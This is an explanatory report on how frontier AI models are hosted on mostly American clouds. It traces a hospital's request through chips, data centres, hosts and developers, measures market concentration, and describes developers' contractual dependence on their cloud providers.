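# Frontier AI on Western Clouds: Concentration, Dependence, Security and Sovereignty

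## How a request reaches a frontier model, and who controls each step

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Examples include Claude, from the American company Anthropic, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who holds that file can run the model on suitable hardware. Training is the process that produces the weights, and inference is running the model to answer a request.

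Running a large model takes powerful servers, which most users rent rather than buy. They send text over a network to somebody else's data centre and get text back. This is a form of cloud computing, which the European Parliament research briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) describes as getting computing resources from a provider on demand over a network. Customers can rent bare virtual machines, a platform with tools for building their own applications, or finished applications such as office software. They may encounter an AI model at any of these levels.

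The Western companies that own this machinery are mostly American. The hyperscalers, the largest data-centre operators, are Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. All five are US companies, and Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that they own most of the world's AI computing power. Europe has its own cloud providers and a few model developers, such as Mistral in Paris, but the Western host serving a user in France is usually a foreign company.

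Suppose a French hospital wants Claude to turn a patient summary into a letter for the family doctor. The hospital is a customer of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. Its software sends the text to Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for calling AI models, in the Paris region. (A cloud region is a group of data centres in one area that the provider runs as a unit.) With current Claude models, the text may well leave France even though the hospital sent it to the Paris region.

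### From the chip to the customer

Chips are the bottom layer. Nvidia and AMD sell theirs to other companies, while Google designs its own, the TPU, and also rents it out. In Microsoft's cloud, Claude runs on Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to an Nvidia statement in Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. A chip maker's power comes from choosing whom to supply and from updating the chips' low-level software after the sale. It does not ordinarily see the hospital's text.

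The data centre provides the building, power and cooling. Amazon and Google run their own, though Epoch AI notes that developers or outside investors own part of some sites, including some used by Elon Musk's xAI. A data centre's owner can cut the power or lock the doors. The owner normally cannot read what the machines compute, although anyone with physical access to a server can attempt attacks that a remote intruder cannot.

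The next layer is the cloud provider, which rents out computing power. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the three largest. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer firms that mainly rent out AI chips. Microsoft rents some capacity from neoclouds and rents it on to its own customers.

The cloud provider also runs the control plane, the software that grants access, routes requests, installs updates and can switch a service off. On Bedrock, the control plane is separate from the systems that process text. The hospital uses a control-plane address to look up which regions may process its requests and to set whether AWS may keep them, but sends the patient summary to a different address. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS can also suspend a customer's access to any model, or to all of Bedrock, if the customer breaks AWS's terms or fails to answer its questions. AWS can do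 this without touching a server in Paris, so the location of the servers does not determine who can stop the service.

The model host is the company whose machines run inference. For the hospital this is AWS again; for OpenAI's models it may be Microsoft, Oracle or CoreWeave. No other outside company has such direct access to the text, because the model ordinarily processes it in readable form in the memory of the host's machines. A host could record the text, add instructions before it, or send it to a cheaper model.

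The layer above the host is the model developer, which is Anthropic in this case and OpenAI or Mistral in others. The developer decides what the model is, which hosts receive it and on what terms. It can also stop a model on machines it neither owns nor runs. InfoQ (2026) reported that on 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke all users' access to both, citing a US export-control directive. Other models on Bedrock kept working. Fable 5 is now generally available again.

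The hospital's software reaches the model through an API, the interface that accepts requests and returns answers. AWS, Microsoft and Anthropic each run one for Claude. Whoever runs it can set limits, reject requests and filter content. Filters on Fable 5.1, for example, block some material on cybersecurity and the life sciences that could be used to cause harm. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, refusals are significantly more common than with earlier Claude models, so a hospital would have to plan for them.

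Many users never deal with an API, because they buy a product that a reseller has built on another company's model. Microsoft does this with Claude in its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the automation company UiPath does it with several developers' models. A reseller handles the text that its users type and can change which model answers, but it may have little control over where the model runs. UiPath tells customers that the model's provider determines which regions are available. Berry (2026) reported in *Data Risks* that when Copilot uses Claude, the data go to Anthropic for processing, mostly in data centres owned by Microsoft's main competitors, Amazon and Google.

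The customer at the top, here the hospital, chooses the route and the settings. It can keep its own log of requests and strip names from the summary before sending it. After that, the hospital depends on what the other companies do and promise.

### Three ways to use a model

The hospital could go directly to the developer. On Anthropic's own service, the Claude Platform, Anthropic controls inference, mostly on computers it rents from Amazon and Google. Anthropic's *Data residency* describes two separate location settings for customers, one for where inference runs and one for where Anthropic stores the data. OpenAI also distinguishes data residency (storage) from inference residency (execution). The distinction matters because a provider can truthfully promise one without the other. In May 2026, the United States was the only storage location on Anthropic's service.

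A second way to reach a model is through a cloud marketplace, where a cloud provider offers models from several developers under one account and one bill. Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry all sell Claude, but they divide the work differently. On Bedrock, AWS runs the model. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS keeps one account per developer in each region, copies the developer's inference software into it, and gives the developer no access to the account, its logs or customers' prompts. Google also hosts and manages the version it sells, according to Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*.

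On Microsoft Foundry, by contrast, Anthropic operates the model. Customers can choose a version hosted on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, or one hosted on Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lists Fable 5.2, the newest generally available Fable model, only for the version on Anthropic's infrastructure. Microsoft runs inference for OpenAI's models and offers a European data zone for them. A bill from Amazon does not show which company operates the model. AWS also sells a second service, Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates, as AWS (2026) announced with Fable 5.

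The third way is an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. *AWS doubles up on enterprise AI with Anthropic, OpenAI deals* (Blackman, 2025) lists open models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral among those on Amazon's cloud. The hospital could run such a model on rented machines, but the cloud provider would still control the hardware and the account. It could instead buy servers and keep them on site. Then no developer could recall the model and no outside host would handle the text, but the hospital would have to pay for and maintain the machines. It also could not run Claude this way, because Anthropic does not release Claude's weights.

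| Route | Who runs the model | Whose machines |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform | Anthropic | Mostly Amazon's and Google's |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS's |
| Claude on Google Cloud | Google | Google's |
| Claude on Microsoft Foundry, Azure version | Anthropic | Microsoft's |
| Claude on Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic version | Anthropic | Anthropic's own or rented infrastructure |
| Open-weight model, rented machines | The hospital | A cloud provider's |
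| Open-weight model, owned machines | The hospital | The hospital's |

### The patient summary, step by step

In this example, the hospital uses Bedrock to access Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. The summary is readable on the hospital's own computers but encrypted on its way to AWS, so the network companies that carry it can't read it. In Paris, AWS checks the hospital's credentials and decides where to process the request.

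Bedrock can keep a request in one region, route it among the regions of one geography such as the EU, or send it to any commercial AWS region in the world. According to AWS's *Claude Opus 5*, Paris does not offer the single-region option for this model. If the hospital chooses EU routing, AWS chooses whether to process the summary in Frankfurt, Stockholm, Milan, Spain, Ireland or Paris. A second type of API address keeps requests in one region, but in Europe it is available only in Stockholm and Ireland. The hospital can therefore keep the text within the EU, or within Sweden or Ireland alone, but not within France alone.

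AWS spreads requests this way to use spare capacity wherever it has some, and distance adds little delay. AWS puts the delay between Zurich and six EU regions at 5 to 29 milliseconds, while the model itself typically takes seconds. AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles* tells customers with residency requirements not to rely on a route's geographic prefix alone, and to look up the destinations for every region from which they send requests. For example, the "eu" route for requests sent from London includes London as a destination, although London is outside the EU.

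The text becomes readable again in the memory of the machine that runs Claude. AWS could log it there but says it does not. AWS (2026) launched Opus 5 on Bedrock with zero data retention as the default. For an earlier model, AWS promised in *Claude Opus 4.7 is now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) that neither its operators nor Anthropic would ever see prompts or responses. These commitments are specific, and AWS would risk a great deal by breaking them, but the hospital cannot confirm them from the letter it gets back.

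The answers change if the hospital uses a stronger model, Fable 5.1, which AWS offers from Paris and every other European region only with worldwide routing. The hospital must also agree to let AWS keep all prompts and outputs for up to 30 days for automated checks, and AWS staff may read what those checks flag. AWS stores the retained text in the region that processed it, so a copy of a French patient's summary could be kept outside the EU for a month. Eligible customers can get an exemption until the end of 2026.

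The holder of that copy has already changed once. When Fable 5 launched in June, AWS told customers that opting in meant their data would leave AWS's security boundary so that Anthropic could look for patterns of misuse. AWS's *Data retention* now states that AWS reviews the data itself and shares nothing with model developers. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which applies to the Fable models on every cloud, still refers to retention by Anthropic and gives 30 days as a minimum, whereas AWS gives it as a maximum. AWS's account is more specific to Bedrock, but a careful hospital would want it written into its contract.

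The hospital would have fewer options through Microsoft. In July, InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) quoted a user who found that the Azure version had a Swedish address but worldwide routing, and another whose client, a large Dutch bank, had ruled it out for that reason. Anthropic's current instructions still list worldwide routing and a US zone, but no European zone.

Several legal systems apply to this letter. French and EU data-protection law binds the hospital, and also AWS when it processes the text on the hospital's behalf. If the data centre is in Sweden or Italy, that country's law applies to it. US authorities can also make demands of AWS because it is an American company, including some for data held abroad. If the hospital uses Opus 5 on Bedrock, Anthropic holds none of the text. But Anthropic is also governed by US law, and the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June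 reached users of Amazon's cloud through an instruction from Anthropic.

### What the hospital needs from its host

The hospital first needs availability, meaning that the service works when a doctor wants the letter. A power failure in the data centre could stop the service. So could a suspended account or a developer that withdraws the model, even if every server in Paris is working.

It also needs confidentiality, which means that others cannot read the data. Location settings only partly help. They determine where the text is, and therefore which local laws apply, but an administrator elsewhere with the right access can still read text on a machine in Frankfurt.

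The hospital also needs integrity, which means that the host runs the promised model unaltered. This need is the easiest to overlook. When the hospital asks for Opus 5, a smaller model, or one with hidden instructions, could produce a letter that looks just as good but leaves out a drug interaction. Anthropic's terms disclaim responsibility for the cloud platforms that host its models, so on Bedrock the hospital relies on AWS's word unless it can obtain technical proof, such as a signed statement from the chip about the software it is running.

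These needs can conflict. AWS promises higher throughput with *Geographic cross-Region inference* than a single region can give, which helps availability, but the text travels to more places. Servers in the hospital's basement would best protect confidentiality and integrity, but availability would depend on the hospital's own technicians.

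## How concentrated the hosting of large models is

The French hospital had several routes to Claude, but most of them ended on machines belonging to Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Whether that is typical depends on what one counts. Concentration in hosting can mean any of five things:

- a few companies own the AI chips;
- a few companies take in most of the spending on cloud services;
- the data centres stand in a few countries;
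- companies from one country control the data centres, wherever they stand;
- developers sell their models through a few channels.

The differences matter in practice because a data centre's exposure to power cuts depends on where it is, while its exposure to US government orders depends on who controls it. The best current figures for the five range from 48% to 71%. None of these figures measures the use of large models, so the common claim that most of that use runs on a few Western clouds needs to be tested separately.

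### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owned the most, about a quarter of the world total. Most of that was in chips it designed itself. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers.

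Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips Nvidia, AMD, Huawei, Google and Amazon have delivered, mainly from the sellers' reported revenue. It then divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. Because many inputs are uncertain, it runs the calculation many times with different plausible values and reports the median. For Google's own chips, the median is almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

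An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The conversion is:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100s. The formula ignores memory, and Epoch AI notes that it is most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit. Inference, which matters most to a host, often depends more on how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory, so the unit is less reliable for it.

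Epoch AI's figures have other gaps as a measure of hosting. Epoch credits rented chips to the company that rents them out, which suits a question about hosts. But chips that Microsoft rents from a neocloud then count as the neocloud's, even though the customer deals only with Microsoft. Meta has roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing power but no cloud division, so outsiders can't rent its chips. The other four companies hold about 60% of the world's total.

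The Chinese figure is probably too low because it leaves out smuggled chips and any computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* included a finding that trade data are consistent with the smuggling of more than $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia. That is not enough to change the ranking, because 5% of the world total was about a million H100-equivalents and the five American companies had some 14 million. Domestic production won't close the gap soon either, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

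The ownership figures are also almost a year old. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so the American share could now be several percentage points higher or lower.

### Who takes in the money

Businesses spent an estimated $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from the market-research firm Synergy Research Group reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Amazon took 26% of this spending, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, for a combined 61%. Oracle and the Chinese company Alibaba followed with 4% each.

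CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* put the top three's combined share at 67% for the second quarter, but the individual shares it listed, 28%, 20% and 15%, add up to only 63%. The 67% most likely covers public cloud alone, without the private clouds that providers run for single customers. Synergy has published separate figures for public cloud before. IEEE ComSoc's *Synergy*, a post on the third quarter of 2022, gave the top three 72% of it. On a like-for-like basis, then, the three companies' share fell from 63% to 61% between the second and third quarters, not from 67%.

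The three companies' combined share has hardly changed over a longer period. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put it at 61% in the third quarter of 2023, 62% a year later and 63% a year after that. It is now back at 61%, while the market has grown from $68 billion to $168 billion a quarter. Over the past year, Amazon's share fell by three percentage points and Google's rose by three.

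These figures cover much more than AI. According to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026), AI-specific services make up about a third of the market. The rest is ordinary data storage and software hosting. Synergy also now counts Anthropic, with 2%, and OpenAI, with about 1%, as cloud providers because they sell access to their models as a platform. Anthropic therefore appears as a competitor of Amazon and Google, although it rents most of its machines from them.

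The same three American companies have a larger share in Europe, where they held 70% of the market in mid-2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers' Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed at about 15% since. Their sales more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion. The largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, had 2% each. Most of the decline came before ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022, so AI did not cause it, and AI had not reversed it by 2025.

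### Where the data centres are, and who runs them

The United States had 55% of the world's hyperscale data-centre capacity in the third quarter of 2025, up from 52% three years earlier, according to TechInsights' *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity*. Capacity is also concentrated within countries. Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026) found that 20 states or metropolitan areas hold 60% of global capacity. Fifteen of those are in the US, and Dublin is the only one in Europe. Northern Virginia and greater Beijing together hold 17%.

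These figures, too, include ordinary computing. In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, all linked to the University of Oxford, looked specifically for AI chips. They picked nine cloud providers that together have about 70% of the world market: Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the US, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China, and Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe. They then checked the providers' customer websites to see which AI chips, if any, each cloud region offered.

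ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* describes a study that found 225 cloud regions, 132 of which had AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries, so most countries had none. In 24 of the 33, the chips were suitable for training, and in the other nine only for inference. Brazil was the only country in South America with AI chips in its cloud regions, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

American companies ran 87 of the 132 AI regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. The regions were more evenly spread by location, with 27 in the EU, 26 in the US and 22 in China. American companies therefore ran at least 61 regions outside the US, and non-European companies ran at least 21 of the 27 in the EU.

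The US share is even higher for the chips themselves. *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, Voronoi's summary of the Oxford work, attributes over 95% of the AI chips to US designers. Only the US and China had any chips from a domestic supplier.

The census counts a region with a few racks of AI chips the same as one with a hundred thousand chips. This is a serious weakness, and it is how the EU can come out level with the US. The census also misses smaller local providers, which matter more in Europe than elsewhere.

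OECD's *AI compute* describes an updated, automated version that queries the providers' systems for each availability zone, a subdivision of a cloud region, and grades the zone by the best chip on offer. It still shows only whether a chip is available, not how many there are. An older Nvidia A100 puts a zone in the same top grade as a much newer B300. The update does not yet cover Huawei, Oracle or CoreWeave. The map itself has changed slightly. Six large providers increased their number of cloud regions by 7% in 2025, with two new ones each in Mexico and Indonesia, according to S&P Global's *Hyperscalers continue global data center expansion despite geopolitical tensions* (2026).

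*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines who operates 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the US. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total investment value, which the paper uses as a stand-in for computing capacity. For projects described as AI-related, the figures were 27% and 56%.

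The 48% could be too low or too high. The researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the value, and without that part the American share rises to three-quarters. But they began by asking a search tool about "sovereign compute projects" and partnerships with large companies, which may have turned up too many announcements naming famous American companies. The data also stop in the third quarter of 2024, and there is little public information on Chinese projects. The World Bank estimates from trade data that the US accounts for 87% of the world's cloud computing exports.

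Government money has so far changed this concentration less than one might expect. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, tracks 185 government-backed AI projects. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects.

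### Who sells the models

Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports these figures from the company's filing for its stock-market listing. The cloud provider bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Anthropic's payments to such partners rose by $2.7 billion compared with the first half of 2025. In the filing, Anthropic warns that the three companies can see its prices and commercial terms and might favour their own models. Anthropic also buys most of its computing power from them under long contracts.

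The 48% figure is the most reliable of the five because it comes from a company's own accounts rather than an outside estimate. But it measures who sells Claude rather than who hosts it. When a customer buys Claude through Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft collects the money while Anthropic operates the model. A customer who buys directly from Anthropic is not counted in the 48%, although the request will often run on Amazon's or Google's machines. The hyperscalers' share of the machines that run Claude is therefore probably well above 48%.

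The figure also covers only one developer. Google sells Gemini through its own cloud and app, so the same calculation would be of little use for Gemini.

### One index, several markets

Economists often sum up concentration in a single number, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. One takes each company's market share in percent, squares it and adds up the squares:

index = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a hundred equal-sized companies score 100. Squaring the market shares gives large companies extra weight. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, which is easier to picture.

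With Synergy's market shares for the third quarter of 2026, the three largest companies contribute 26² + 19² + 16² = 1,293. Oracle and Alibaba add 16 each, SpaceX (which now owns Elon Musk's xAI) adds 9, and Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce add 4 each. Twelve companies with about 1% each add another 12, for a total of 1,358. The companies in the remaining tenth of the market are too small to make a difference. The result is equivalent to a market of about seven equal companies, which doesn't seem alarming. The total has also fallen, since the top three alone contributed 1,410 a year earlier.

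But that treats every company as an independent alternative, which is wrong for many purposes. If the hospital is worried about a US government order, Amazon and Microsoft are one source of risk, so it makes sense to add up the shares of all companies from the same country before squaring. The American companies that Synergy names have about 79% of world cloud spending, the Chinese ones 10% and SAP 1%. Grouped this way, the index rises to more than 6,300.

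For a customer who will consider only the three big clouds, the index is about 3,475 if their relative shares match those in the world market. In Europe, Synergy puts the top three's combined market share at 70%, which implies an index of at least 1,630, even if the three were equal in size.

The index can also be calculated for chips, though less exactly. Google has about 25% of them and Meta about 10%, while Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together have 36%. The index is between 1,200 and 1,500, depending on how that 36% is divided among the three.

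| What counts as the market | Index | Equal-sized competitors |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips worldwide, by owner | About 1,200 to 1,500 | 7 to 8 |
| Cloud spending worldwide, by company | About 1,360 | 7 |
| Cloud spending in Europe, by company | At least 1,630 | 6 at most |
| The three largest clouds only | About 3,475 | 3 |
| Cloud spending worldwide, by home country of the company | At least 6,300 | Fewer than 2 |

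The same data can therefore support "fairly competitive" when concentration is measured by company and "close to a monopoly" when it is measured by country. The past year's newcomers, SpaceX, Anthropic and CoreWeave, lower the index by company but not by country, because all three are American.

American companies' share of the cloud market reflects foreign dependence as well as domestic purchases. The Russian news site ServerNews (2026) reports that the US made up 44% of the market by geography in the same quarter, while American companies took in at least 79%. So even if American customers bought only from American companies, at least a third of the world's cloud spending would come from foreign customers buying from American companies.

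### Does most use run on a few Western clouds?

Five companies own 71% of the chips, but the share of AI use that runs on their machines may be different, because many of the chips are used for other things.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Cloud providers running OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own APIs may add up to five percentage points. The AI laboratories inside Google and Meta used perhaps another 15%. The total is probably under half, and it includes training and research as well as inference. Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual work.

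A large part of the rest goes to recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see. Outside estimates put their share of Meta's AI computing at about half in mid-2025. Some of the remaining chips run open-weight models, models from smaller developers, or systems for images, biology and robotics. Some of that is large-model use, but nobody outside the companies can say how much.

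The big developers' share of the world's computing power is growing. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's grew threefold, and Anthropic's was probably growing faster than OpenAI's. If two developers with a combined 20% share kept growing fourfold a year while the world total grew threefold, their share would reach 40% within two and a half years.

China also complicates estimates of concentration because it largely serves its own market with its own hosts. All Chinese companies together owned about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million. But China's share of the world's requests could be several times its share of the chips, because a small, efficient model can answer many more requests on the same chip than a large one.

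The natural unit for measuring use is the token, a piece of text, often a word or part of one, that models read and write. Google's APIs for its own models were processing almost 32 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2026, or about 46 trillion a day, according to IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026*. That was more than four times the rate of a year earlier. Calculating Google's market share would require the same count from Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese hosts, but hosts publish few comparable figures. Such a share would also count a token from a small model that sorts emails the same as one from a frontier model that writes software.

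The claim is much stronger if restricted to the leading American models. OpenAI gets its computing mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google, Meta and xAI mostly use their own. The main hosts are therefore seven companies, counting xAI's parent SpaceX, and all are American. Developers are adding hosts, but the new ones are American too. OpenAI has added Amazon and Google, and Anthropic has added CoreWeave and SpaceX.

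The leading American models run mostly on machines owned by a handful of American companies. Given who owns the chips, the same is likely true of most large-model computing outside China. A few Western clouds may well handle most of the world's large-model use, counted in requests or tokens, but the published figures are not enough to establish this.

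## Why developers and customers find it hard to leave

Market shares measure concentration across a whole market, so even exact figures would not show how badly the French hospital would fare without Amazon. That is a question of dependence, which is a relation between two parties. A depends on B to the extent that losing B would hurt A, replacing B would take A a long time, and B would lose less from the break than A. The definition compares their losses because a supplier that would suffer as much as its customer has little to threaten it with.

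Customers can depend little on any one supplier in a concentrated market and heavily on one in a fragmented market. Suppose three hosts each have a third of a market, and all run the same open-weight model behind the same kind of API. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 3 × 33.3², or about 3,330, which is very high. But a customer can change hosts by editing an address in its software, so it doesn't depend on any one of them as long as the others have spare capacity. Suppose instead that forty companies each supply 2.5% of a country's hospitals with record-keeping software. The index is only 40 × 2.5² = 250, but if every supplier stores records in its own format and switching takes two years, each hospital depends heavily on its supplier.

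Concentration can turn into dependence because AI hosts often have no spare capacity. When a few companies own most of the chips and have already rented them out, a customer that has to move may not find another host that can take it.

### What Anthropic owes its hosts

Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, describes the terms on which it buys computing power. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a minimum amount whether or not it uses the capacity. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it owes that company the difference. TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google* reports that amendments soon raised two of the minimums.

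| Host | October filing | November amendments | Runs until | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Serious breach that Google fails to remedy |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Unchanged | April 2036 | Serious breach that Amazon fails to remedy |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | At least $47.2 billion | Mid-2033 | The same, or for capacity Microsoft never delivered |
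| SpaceXAI (SpaceX's AI unit) | Up to $120.5 billion | Unchanged | 2029 | 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

Press totals differ partly because some writers add minimum figures ("at least") to maximum ones ("up to"). *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives a total of at least $389.9 billion for these four hosts, which is the sum of the October figures. But the SpaceXAI figure is a maximum. The other three are minimums, and they totaled $269.4 billion in October and $278.5 billion in November.

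Other totals cover more than cloud services. The $900.9 billion in EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) includes leases of chips and supporting infrastructure. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, Reuters took its figure of $518 billion from an earlier confidential draft, and MarketWatch reached $807 billion by adding firm commitments to possible spending.

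Anthropic could not easily cope with losing a large cloud provider. It says demand for its models consistently exceeds its computing power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and it has been buying capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Replacing Amazon or Google could therefore take more than a year.

If Anthropic chose to leave, it would also have to keep paying its current clouds their contracted minimums while it paid a new host. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, spreads those minimums evenly over the contracts and gets about $34 billion a year for the three clouds. That is half of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic could pay both for a while, since it had about $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit at the end of September.

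Some of Anthropic's financing depends on its cloud suppliers. Amazon has promised up to $15 billion more in $5 billion steps, which Anthropic unlocks by reaching computing-capacity milestones under their commercial agreements. If Anthropic moved away from Amazon, it could lose access to that money. Amazon has this influence even though its shares carry no votes and it has no seat on the board, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*.

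The cloud providers would lose a lot too. Anthropic's minimum commitment makes up about 19% of the value of services that AWS customers have contracted for but not yet received. Mint's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Amazon built a data centre in Indiana exclusively for Anthropic, that Google was expected to own about 13% of the company after the listing, and that Google has guaranteed $19 billion of Anthropic's rent for a site in Kentucky. Corey Quinn, a consultant on cloud costs, told reporters that the ten-year Amazon contract would almost certainly be renegotiated long before it ends.

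Amazon and Anthropic depend on each other, but Anthropic is the more dependent. If the relationship broke down while chips were scarce, Amazon could rent its machines to someone else. Anthropic would have fewer machines to serve its customers and would still face competing models from Amazon and Google.

Anthropic likewise warns in its prospectus that moving work to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming", as quoted by Hindustan Times. It describes the clouds as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" and adds that these ties have already drawn antitrust scrutiny. In an earlier draft, it warned that conflicts of interest could "adversely affect our access to compute", according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

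Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are not forecasts. Anthropic also presents the partnerships as an advantage, because the cloud providers' sales staff reach customers it could not easily reach alone. In return, the providers kept about 16 cents of every dollar they took in for Claude in 2025.

### OpenAI's new terms with Microsoft

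OpenAI was once more closely tied to a single host than Anthropic is now. OpenAI now uses five large hosts, but until this year its contract with Microsoft limited where it could sell its models.

On 27 April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms. Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and OpenAI's products appear first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to (Microsoft, 2026). But OpenAI may now serve all its products to customers on any cloud. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap.

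OpenAI loosened its tie to Microsoft partly by making a large new commitment to Amazon. The reported trigger was OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon, which Microsoft thought might break its contract with OpenAI. Amazon had agreed in February to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. index.vn's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity* reports that OpenAI in turn added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion contract with AWS. OpenAI also made AWS the only outside cloud that may distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses.

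In October OpenAI's models came to Google Cloud, which put them on all three major American clouds (Slashdot, *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms*, 2026). *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that Microsoft has been developing its own frontier models. OpenAI and Microsoft would each lose less from a break now than a year ago.

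### Several hosts, one country

Using several hosts helps against problems that affect one host at a time, such as a price dispute, a technical failure or a host that favours its own models. It helps much less against anything that affects all American hosts together.

A simple calculation shows the difference. Let p be the chance that a given host fails the developer in a year for reasons of its own, and q the chance of an event that stops all American hosts at once. With n American hosts, the chance of losing every one of them is:

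q + (1 − q) × pⁿ

Suppose p is 5% and q is 1%. The developer's risk is then 5.95% with one host, 1.25% with two and 1.01% with three. These percentages are invented, but whatever the values, adding American hosts can't bring the risk below q. To get below q, the developer would need a host that the shared event can't affect.

Anthropic has one large non-American host under contract, the British neocloud Nscale. The agreement is worth up to $44.6 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B*, or about 5% of Anthropic's total commitments. Nscale gets its chips from Nvidia. A foreign host also can't protect a developer from an order addressed to the developer itself, such as the one that led Anthropic to have Amazon withdraw Fable 5 in June.

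The calculation covers only the case in which a developer loses every host. Losing one of three equal hosts would still remove a third of a developer's computing power, and the other two may have no spare capacity. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst argues that Anthropic has more room for error than smaller laboratories because it has spread its computing across several providers, but distinguishes contracted capacity from capacity that is already running. Lambda, an American neocloud and one of Anthropic's newer suppliers, missed a deadline for leasing a site, and either side may now cancel their $34.9 billion contract, although Anthropic says it does not intend to.

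Flexible contracts carry risks too. SpaceXAI can also end its contract with Anthropic on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could lose a large block of capacity in spring 2027, much faster than it could replace it.

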